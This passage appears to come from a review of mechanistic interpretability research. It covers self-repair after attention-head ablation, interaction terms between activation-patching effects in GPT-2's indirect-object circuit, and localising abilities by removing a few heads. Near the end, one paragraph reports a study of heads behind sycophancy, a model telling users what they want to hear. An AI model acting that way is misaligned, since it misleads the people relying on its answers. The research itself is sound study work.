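It has been hard to tell whether repair grows or shrinks in larger models, because removing the same number of heads does more damage in some models than in others. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) instead removed about the same direct contribution from each model. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated heads that retrieve the indirect object, stopping when the direct loss in each model reached about 0.8 logits, and divided the response into four parts. The first part comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

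All values in the table are in logits. Subtracting the four middle columns from the direct loss gives the loss at the output.

| Model | Direct loss | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
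| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models fully compensated for the loss, and the correct name's lead grew slightly. In the 12B model, 68% of the loss reached the output. The repair came mainly from weaker suppression in the 410M model and almost entirely from other heads in the next two models. An explanation that fits one model may therefore fail for the next size up, even when the training data are the same.

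The total for other heads in the 12B model is small, but some individual changes are larger. When Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 heads that responded most helpfully, the loss at the output rose by 0.30 logits, far more than the 0.07 that all the heads together had restored. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

Haider and colleagues took their smaller circuits in larger models as a sign that scale adds redundancy, but these results suggest that any extra redundancy does not improve repair, at least for this task. Results from a second model family, OPT, partly support this. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads by storing the heads' weights at low precision, 41% of the direct loss reached the output in the smallest OPT model and 98% in the largest.

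However, each size has only one trained model, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training. The largest model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. These measurements don't cover the much larger models now in use, and the jump between 1.4B and 2.8B gives little basis for extending the trend to them.

### What a small drop can mean

If ablating a head hardly changes performance, the head may be unimportant, or other components may have made up for its loss. The output alone is not enough to tell which.

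The same problem applies to small groups of heads. In Pythia-410M, ablating the retrieval heads increases the right name's lead, which would suggest that they are slightly harmful. In Pythia-12B, the same test would show that they matter. An experimenter comparing the two results might conclude that only the larger model relies on retrieval heads, even though their direct contribution is about the same in both models.

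Rushing and Nanda think self-repair poses a limited danger for finding circuits. An experimenter only needs to know whether a head belongs to the circuit, and the most important heads have effects large enough to stand out even after partial repair. This argument is reasonable for average behaviour on ordinary text, but less reassuring for a narrow task, where repair can be complete, as it was in the three smaller Pythia models. They acknowledge this exception.

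Comparing a head's direct effect with the loss from ablating it can reveal repair, but only for heads that write directly to the output. Researchers can also freeze the later components so that they cannot respond, but the resulting loss does not necessarily match the head's original contribution. When Gupta and colleagues froze both the backup and the copy-suppression heads in the 2.8B model, the loss was 1.77 logits, twice the direct contribution removed by the ablation. Freezing puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own, since the later heads behave as if the ablated ones were still there.

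The most direct way to check for backup heads is to ablate the suspected backups along with the original heads. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This check only works if the experimenter already knows which heads to suspect, and single ablations don't identify them reliably, because a head whose removal alone has no measurable effect could be either a backup or irrelevant.

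Backup heads may also explain some of the disagreement between gating fits. A fit that closed the name movers and kept the backups open would select heads that can do the task but don't normally do it.

### Learned function or by-product

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward having spare components. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would also reward robustness. Without some such pressure, it is unclear why a model would learn self-repair, because nobody ablates components during normal use and the spare capacity would be wasted.

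Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the indirect-object task increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9, but describes the experiment as an initial investigation. Self-repair was also measured in absolute logits, so it could have grown because fine-tuning increased the head's own contribution and left more to repair.

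Normalisation is a by-product, since it rescales whatever remains in the residual stream. Weaker erasure can be one too, as the 70% rule example shows. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this second explanation accounts for most of what researchers call self-repair. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the signal in the intact model, and ablation only makes that response visible.

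To test this, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is their normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is their value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. If a component is a spare that switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If it always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

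contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at two others, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The slope was negative for 52 components, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

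In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the intervention could affect followed the same law, each with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup behaviour is the release of an opposition that was already present.

The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, but a negative slope does not show that a head opposes the answer. A head that gradually substitutes for the name movers, supporting the answer more as they weaken, also has a negative slope. The experiments also rely mainly on one task and on components chosen because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the share of components with negative slopes may not be typical.

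Rushing and Nanda offer a third explanation for the backup name movers: several heads can do the same job, and later ones usually do it only if an earlier one hasn't. On general text, the "backup" heads also move names without any ablation. On the indirect-object task, they start doing so when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that they are ordinary name movers whose input changes once an earlier head has moved the name. If the earlier head is removed, that change doesn't happen, and a later head moves the name instead.

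This account fits the four backups that behave most like name movers, except 9.0, which cannot respond to the knockout. It fits the others less well, and it does not explain repair by normalisation or MLP neurons. It also means that backup heads can really substitute for the knocked-out heads even if training did not select for that function. Showing that training selected for repair would require training models under different conditions and comparing how well they recover, which none of these studies did.

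If Ahmad and colleagues are right about the straight lines, a head may respond to earlier heads in a fixed way even though its contribution to the task varies. It would still not have a fixed role in the sense used here, because a backup head's contribution depends on whether the name movers are on.

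## Measuring how far one head's effect depends on the others

An experimenter can measure how strongly one head's effect depends on the others by measuring that effect with the rest of the model in two different states and taking the difference. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of activation patching already provide both measurements.

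### Two patching effects and their difference

When an experimenter noises one head, by patching its corrupted output into a clean run, the fall in the task score is the natural indirect effect (NIE), a term from the statistics of causation. When the experimenter denoises the head instead, the rise in the score is the pure indirect effect (PIE). The two effects differ by an interaction term (INT):

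NIE = PIE + INT

Written out in terms of the four runs,

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

where Y is the score, the first entry is the prompt the model runs on, and the second is the prompt that supplies the head's output.

The two-head models from the first section give simple values. Suppose both heads are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one.

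| Combination | NIE of head A | PIE of head A | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 |

INT is negative when a head matters less with the rest of the model in its clean state, as under OR, and positive when the head matters more, as under AND. It is zero under ADDER, where A's effect does not depend on the other heads.

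Here, "the rest of the model" includes the residual stream that enters the head's layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer, all of which change with the prompt. INT therefore mixes a head's dependence on other heads with its dependence on the words in the prompt.

### Close prompts and nearly linear layers

INT vanishes if the later layers simply add the effects of what they receive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on its size:

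|INT| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in everything that bypasses the head) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

The two changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted values. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the score changes as the residual stream moves, and it is zero for a linear computation.

Suppose the score is z + z², where z is the sum of the head's output and everything else, both of which are 0 on the corrupted prompt. If both are 1 on the clean prompt, the NIE is 6 − 2 = 4 and the PIE is 2, so INT is 2, half of the NIE. If both are 0.1 on the clean prompt, the NIE is 0.13 and the PIE is 0.11, so INT is 0.02, about 15% of the NIE.

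To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by NIE and again by PIE. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
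| Indirect objects | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A small change of wording | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | A different starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | A different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the high correlations to close prompts, but similar wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of the starting year. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. Some of the disagreement may also concern the order of heads that barely affect the task.

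Using very similar prompts keeps INT small, but it can hide part of the mechanism. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects the repetition responds to both in nearly the same way. All four induction heads of the indirect-object circuit then rank outside the top 26 by NIE. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, one of them, head 5.5, ranks second.

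Testing a method on artificial models can hide the problem too. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, producing models with known circuits. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so the effects of different components are mostly additive. A circuit-finding method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

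### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

The next table shows ten of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. The values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs and refer to the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
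| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.361 | −0.359 | 0.002 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

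Restoring head 9.9 in a run on an unrelated prompt can add 2.575 to the logit difference. Patching it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so nearly nine tenths of the head's potential effect is missing from the measurement most researchers use. For head 9.6, the measured effect changes sign, because restoring the head raises the logit difference but patching it in the clean run raises it too.

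The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern, with a PIE near zero and a large NIE. This resembles AND, partly because of the choice of prompts. The corrupted prompt uses the same template with new names, so it normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Information about where a name was repeated can hardly help the model choose between two absent names. The large INT shows that the effect of these heads depends on having the right context, but it doesn't identify which other heads the effect depends on.

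Each ranking misses a different group of heads. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank 4th to 12th by PIE but 15th to 128th by NIE. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does so by PIE, where it ranks 19th.

These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average PIE.

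### From single heads to sets of heads

INT compares one head with everything else at once. To find out how two particular heads interact, the experimenter ablates them separately and together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the result as

loss from ablating A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term, the cross-interaction (xINT), is the change in either head's NIE once the other head is off. Under OR, turning off one head has no effect and turning off both gives a loss of 1, so xINT is +1. Under AND, turning off either head or both gives a loss of 1, so xINT is −1.

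These signs are the opposite of those for INT. In the two-head model, INT is A's effect with B on minus A's effect with B off, and xINT is the negative of that difference.

For a larger set, the formula gains a term for every pair, every triple and so on, which makes about 67 million terms for 26 heads. Testing all the pairs can miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three heads can do a task alone, each head's individual effect and every pair term are zero, and the whole loss of 1 appears in the term for the triple.

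Gong and colleagues prove that removing a group of other heads changes a head's effect by the sum of all the interaction terms that link the head to members of that group. Two measurements, one before the removal and one after, therefore give this sum but not the individual terms.

The pairs in the indirect-object circuit mostly fit what Wang and colleagues described. S-inhibition heads use information from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 pairs between the two groups have a negative xINT. The strongest interaction, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Turning off 8.6 therefore cuts the NIE of 5.5 from 1.082 to 0.579. If the two heads formed a pure AND, it would fall to zero, so 5.5 must also affect the output through other routes.

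S-inhibition heads also affect how much harm the negative name movers do. Without head 8.6, the NIE of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, although the negative name movers and the duplicate-token heads both have a positive INT. The sign of a head's INT alone therefore does not show which kind of relationship the head has with a given group.

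A head's role can change even when its INT is near zero. Head 11.2 has an INT of only 0.002, but it changes from harming the task to helping it when the name movers are off. Interactions with different parts of the model can cancel out, and INT covers only the two states that the experimenter compared.

### Which backup heads respond

The cross-interactions test the eight backup heads in more detail. The last column is the sum of each head's NIE in the intact model and its xINT with the three name movers.

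| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | NIE, name movers on | NIE, name movers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | yes | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | yes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | yes | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | yes | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 9.7 | no | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.9 | no | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | no | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | no | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have almost no additional effect when the name movers are turned off. The largest changes occur in two heads that behave differently from name movers. Head 10.2 copies both names, and head 11.2 normally supports the wrong one. This fits poorly with the view that the name-mover-like heads are spare copies that take over the job, and with Rushing and Nanda's account, in which such a head moves the name if an earlier one hasn't.

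The studies used different measures, so the result does not fully refute either view. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the logits, while the NIE also includes how later components respond. A head could write more of the right name while a later component cancels the gain.

Gong and colleagues used yet another measure when they found that backups outrank other heads 94% of the time by growth in effect. It counts changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whether or not they favour the right name. If three of the eight backups had ranked no better than chance, the figure could not have exceeded about 81%, so most of the three must gain influence on the output in some form. They may raise the scores of both names equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

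### The same heads helping and harming

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of different sets of heads with their outputs on the prompts with unrelated names. The clearest reversal involved the 118 heads outside the circuit.

| Ablated heads | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage (a loss of 3.68) than ablating only the circuit (4.75). Ablating only the heads outside the circuit gives a loss of 1.44, so if the two effects added up, ablating every head would give 6.19. The actual loss is about 2.5 lower, close to the published cross-interaction of −2.52 between the two sets.

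With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads contribute 1.44 to the model's performance. With the circuit ablated, the same heads contribute 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08 on the same prompts, so the model does better when they are ablated too. This reversal occurred on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, where ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit.

When all 144 heads carry information from an unrelated prompt, the last position receives nothing about "Mary" or "John", so the model should not prefer either name. A fall of 3.68 therefore probably brings the logit difference close to zero, and a fall of 4.75 takes it below zero, which means that without the circuit, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name.

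The 1.44 figure also measures how far the circuit falls short of the full model. It is about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported, but they used mean ablation and kept heads only at particular token positions.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

NIE and PIE describe a head in two states of the model. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested ten of the indirect-object heads in every combination of on and off, 1,024 in all, using mean ablation. For each head there are 512 settings of the other nine, and in each setting they recorded how much turning the head on raised the logit difference. They then split the largest of these gains into three parts:

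unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain with the other nine heads off − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain with the other nine heads off

Under OR, a head's gain is 1 with its partner off and 0 with its partner on, so its effect is entirely redundant. Under AND, the gain is 0 with the partner off and 1 with it on, so the effect is entirely synergistic. Under ADDER, the gain is 0.5 in both cases, so the effect is entirely unique. The effect of a head with a fixed role would have no redundant or synergistic part.

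| Head | Group | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

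None of the ten heads had a fixed effect. Even the gain from 4.11, which varied least, ranged from −0.04 to 0.44. Six heads (the four S-inhibition heads, 5.5 and 3.0) helped in all 512 settings, though by varying amounts. Head 9.6 helped in some settings and harmed in others. It also had both effects when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched it in the two directions.

The ranges run from the smallest gain to the largest, so they show how far an effect can move rather than how much it usually varies. They also depend on which heads the analysis includes, and a head's contribution is "unique" only relative to the heads that the experimenter switched. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the method to 26 heads, using a slightly different list from Wang and colleagues, the unique contribution of head 8.6 fell from 0.32 to 0.02.

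Aghilar and colleagues argue that activation patching nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, because turning on any one of them alone has little effect. But researchers more often patch one head while all the others are on, and 4.11 is easy to find that way, since its NIE ranks seventh of all 144 heads.

They also scored pairs of heads for synergy and redundancy. Synergy is the largest amount in any setting by which a pair's joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, and redundancy is the largest amount by which the joint gain falls short of that sum. Pairs with one induction head and one S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, which agrees with the negative xINT between those groups. The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, which makes sense because both signal where the repeated name first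 appeared.

Their claim that heads of the same group are mainly redundant does not match their own averages. Pairs of name movers scored 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and pairs of S-inhibition heads scored 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. A pair can have both scores because it may be redundant in one setting and synergistic in another, which a single signed number such as xINT cannot show.

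### Synergy without intervention

Some researchers infer interactions between heads from how their activity varies together, without ablating anything. This is weaker evidence, because two heads can vary together without affecting the same output. For example, if two heads both attend to the previous token but no later component uses either one, their activity is closely related but they have no joint effect on the task. Heads can also interact without varying together. If the two heads of an OR pair write the same constant signal on every prompt, their activity shows no statistical relationship, although the effect of ablating one depends completely on the other.

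*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 grade-school maths problems. The interaction score for a pair of heads is the mutual information between their records, which measures how much knowing one record reduces uncertainty about the other and can never be negative. The scores for triples were all negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among heads.

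The published scores probably have a simpler explanation, which is that they reflect the number of examples rather than any interaction between heads. Each record is a sequence of positions, and if a head's sequence is different on every problem, the estimated entropy reaches its maximum for 500 examples, ln 500 = 6.215. If this is true of both heads in a pair, the score is 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, whether or not the heads are related. Nearly all the pairs in the first layer of BERT scored 6.215. The same saturation makes the score for triples negative.

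Bouchaffra also used the scores to choose which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random removal was sometimes better. This experiment intervenes on the model, but it tests whether the scores find unimportant heads, not whether the heads interact.

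In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the size of each head's output while a model wrote its answer. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from both heads together and how much was available from either one alone. Heads that scored higher on the first measure were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing such heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing heads that scored higher on the second measure reduced it least.

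The ablations are good evidence that the score is related to importance, but not that the heads are synergistic. Testing for synergy would require comparing the loss from removing two heads together with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Middle-layer heads may also matter more for reasons unrelated to how they combine information.

### When separate effects add up

There is good evidence that heads' separate effects often predict the results of joint ablations, and interactions matter less if this holds for most joint ablations. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a vector of weights, and ablated a random 2.5% of them at a time. An additive model, with one fixed number per component for each text, accurately predicted the effect of new random ablations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization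 in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses an additive model to find task-specific heads and treats interactions as unnecessary for that purpose.

However, randomly ablating a small share of components is a favourable test. At a rate of 2.5%, both members of a given pair are ablated together in only one of 1,600 trials, so even a strong interaction between them adds little to the average error. An OR pair would look almost irrelevant, since each member matters only in the 2.5% of trials when the other is ablated. The components were also much smaller than heads, so a random draw would almost never remove a whole head.

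Larger and less random ablations give mixed results. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) removed one head and one MLP on an indirect-object prompt, and their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by a relative 0.124, which may be small enough for many purposes. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted models with and without interactions to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using history questions from MMLU. Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

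Ablation effects are more clearly non-additive for groups of heads that serve one function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared ablating five induction heads in each of several models with ablating a larger group of connected heads that included them. Ablating the five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that a model gets from seeing a text repeated. In the four models where the five heads mattered by themselves, the separate effects of ablating them and ablating the rest of the group summed to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. One would expect this if the two parts depend on each other, or if ablating either part already removes most of the same ability and leaves little for the other ablation to remove.

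Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one, which starts at 0. Their effects are additive in logits. In probabilities, the first head raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 88% and the second raises it from 88% to 98%, so the heads look partly redundant.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the top ten heads together had 0.963 times the summed effect of ablating them separately for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. The ratios above 1 do not by themselves show that the heads interact, because the effects were measured with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. The ratio can therefore exceed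 1 even when the changes in the logits add up.

Additive estimates are reasonable for making a first list of candidate heads and for predicting the effect of removing a few heads with unrelated functions from an otherwise intact model. They are unreliable when the removed heads may be able to replace one another, when one uses another's output, and in searches such as causal head gating, which close a large share of the heads at once.

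## Disabling one ability by removing a few heads

If the effects of heads add up well enough, an experimenter can shortlist the heads that a task depends on without testing each one separately. Bair, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026). Their results are the best evidence for selective damage in large language models. In one model, switching off five of its 784 heads cut accuracy on a maths benchmark from 82.6% to 22.1%, while the average score on four unrelated benchmarks fell by one percentage point.

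### Finding heads from random ablations

The obvious way to find such heads is a greedy search. The experimenter ablates each head in turn, leaves off the one whose removal hurts performance most, and repeats until five heads are off. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes 5,120 evaluations.

Bair and colleagues ablate random groups of heads instead:

1. Draw a set of random masks, each of which switches off a small share of the heads (1% to 5% in the final settings).
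2. For each mask, set those heads' outputs to zero and measure the score on a sample of the task.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from which heads were off.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The regression assumes that

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the scores, and β₀ is the score with every head on. Φ is a table with a row for each mask and a column for each head, containing 1 where the mask switches the head off and 0 elsewhere. The unknown x lists the effect of switching off each head. The error ε contains everything else, including interactions between heads.

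With 100 masks and 1,024 heads, many different values of x would fit the scores equally well. Lasso, a form of regression suited to such cases, chooses among them by minimising

(1/2M) × Σ(y − β₀ − Φx)² + λ × Σ|xⱼ|

where M is the number of masks. The second term adds a cost for every effect that differs from zero, so the solution sets most of them to exactly zero.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task, and additivity, meaning that removing several heads lowers task performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. If both assumptions hold, compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of masks needed grows roughly with k × log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads.

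For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, the final search used 100 masks, each turning off about 20 heads, balanced so that each head was off in about two masks. If maths depends heavily on one head, both of that head's masks will score badly. The 100 masks form 4,950 pairs, so usually no other head shares the same pair, and the regression can identify the head. But if the masks are random, there is about a one-in-five chance that another head has the same pair, and then the scores cannot separate the two.

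This design favours heads that have no backup, because any two given heads would be off in the same mask only about once in 25 such searches.

The search with 100 masks needs about 50 times fewer evaluations than the greedy search and about 10 times fewer than ablating each head once. These figures count only the final search, so the reduction is smaller when suitable settings aren't already known. Bair and colleagues chose the number of masks and the share of heads separately for each model and task, and running all nine settings they recommend trying first would take 1,800 evaluations.

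Compressed sensing takes less compute than greedy search, but removing the heads it finds does slightly less damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads found by greedy search lowered maths accuracy by 55.4 points, compared with 48.4 for those found by compressed sensing. The gap was similar or smaller for code and swearing but large for rhyming, where the drops were 59.3 and 34.5 points.

### Removing five heads

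Bair and colleagues tested maths, coding, swearing and rhyming in six instruction-tuned models. They tested maths with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and coding with MBPP, which asks for short Python programs. For swearing, they counted the swear words in the answers to 12 prompts that ask for them, and for rhyming they used 113 prompts.

Each cell in the table gives the score before and after removing the five heads found for that ability, averaged over three runs. The swearing scores are percentages of the intact model's count. The last column gives the range of average losses on four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU.

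| Model | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming | General loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 0.5–2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 0.1–1.8 |
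| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 0.3–3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 0.2–2.6 |

The largest loss on a standard benchmark was about 60 points, for maths in Qwen 2.5 7B. Coding was easy to disable in the Qwen models but much harder in the Llama models, which kept more than three quarters of their score.

The damage depends on which heads are removed. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points on average and hardly affected most other tasks. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they were replaced with zeros. These heads therefore do more than supply a constant, unlike the neurons in Yavuz's first experiment.

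In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five maths heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations. GSM8K requires a written solution, while the Arithmetic score depends on the probability the model assigns to a short answer, so the heads must matter for more than writing long answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score by only 2 points, from 51.7 to 49.7. In that model, the heads support something needed for GSM8K's word problems but not for plain calculation.

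Most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two heads, 15.13 and 16.21 (layer and head, counted from zero). Removing only these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified both and found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and 15.13 to the second. All four search methods that Bair and colleagues tried ranked both heads in the top five for GSM8K.

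The rest of the list is much less stable. With 100 masks, the top five contained on average only a third of the top five from ablating each head once. Code, swearing and rhyming each had one head that all four methods found, while the others varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found a shared core with changing extras in repeated searches, although here the core is only one or two heads.

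The average general loss can hide a larger drop on a single benchmark. Removing the rhyming heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4 to 70.5, and removing the coding heads lowered it to 71.3. The swearing results are also hard to interpret, because an instruction-tuned model that starts to refuse the prompts gets the same low count as one that can no longer produce the words. Another difficulty is that Bair and colleagues used about half of the 12 prompts to find the heads.

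They conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but the table gives this little support. The five maths heads account for 69% of the GSM8K score in the 1B Llama model, 62% in the 3B model and 52% in the 8B model. In the Qwen models, the share rises from 50% at 3B to 73% at 7B and falls to 51% at 14B. The 14B model also starts below the 3B model on both maths and code, so the scoring may have missed some of its correct answers. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so removing them could be expected to do less damage, but even allowing for this, the results show no consistent trend.

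### Heads that several tasks need

The search sometimes returned heads that many tasks depend on. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and excluded them from the task-specific lists. These heads appeared in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The selectivity in the table is therefore partly a result of excluding them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing head 1.29 alone lowered the average maths score by 81.3 points, the code score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and always wrote a function for checking prime numbers on MBPP. Swearing and rhyming hardly changed, so the model does not need this head for every task.

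Universal heads may explain why Li and Subramani found so little selectivity when they ablated whole circuits. A full circuit includes components that other tasks also need, such as universal heads. Bair and colleagues excluded the shared heads and removed a few of the others.

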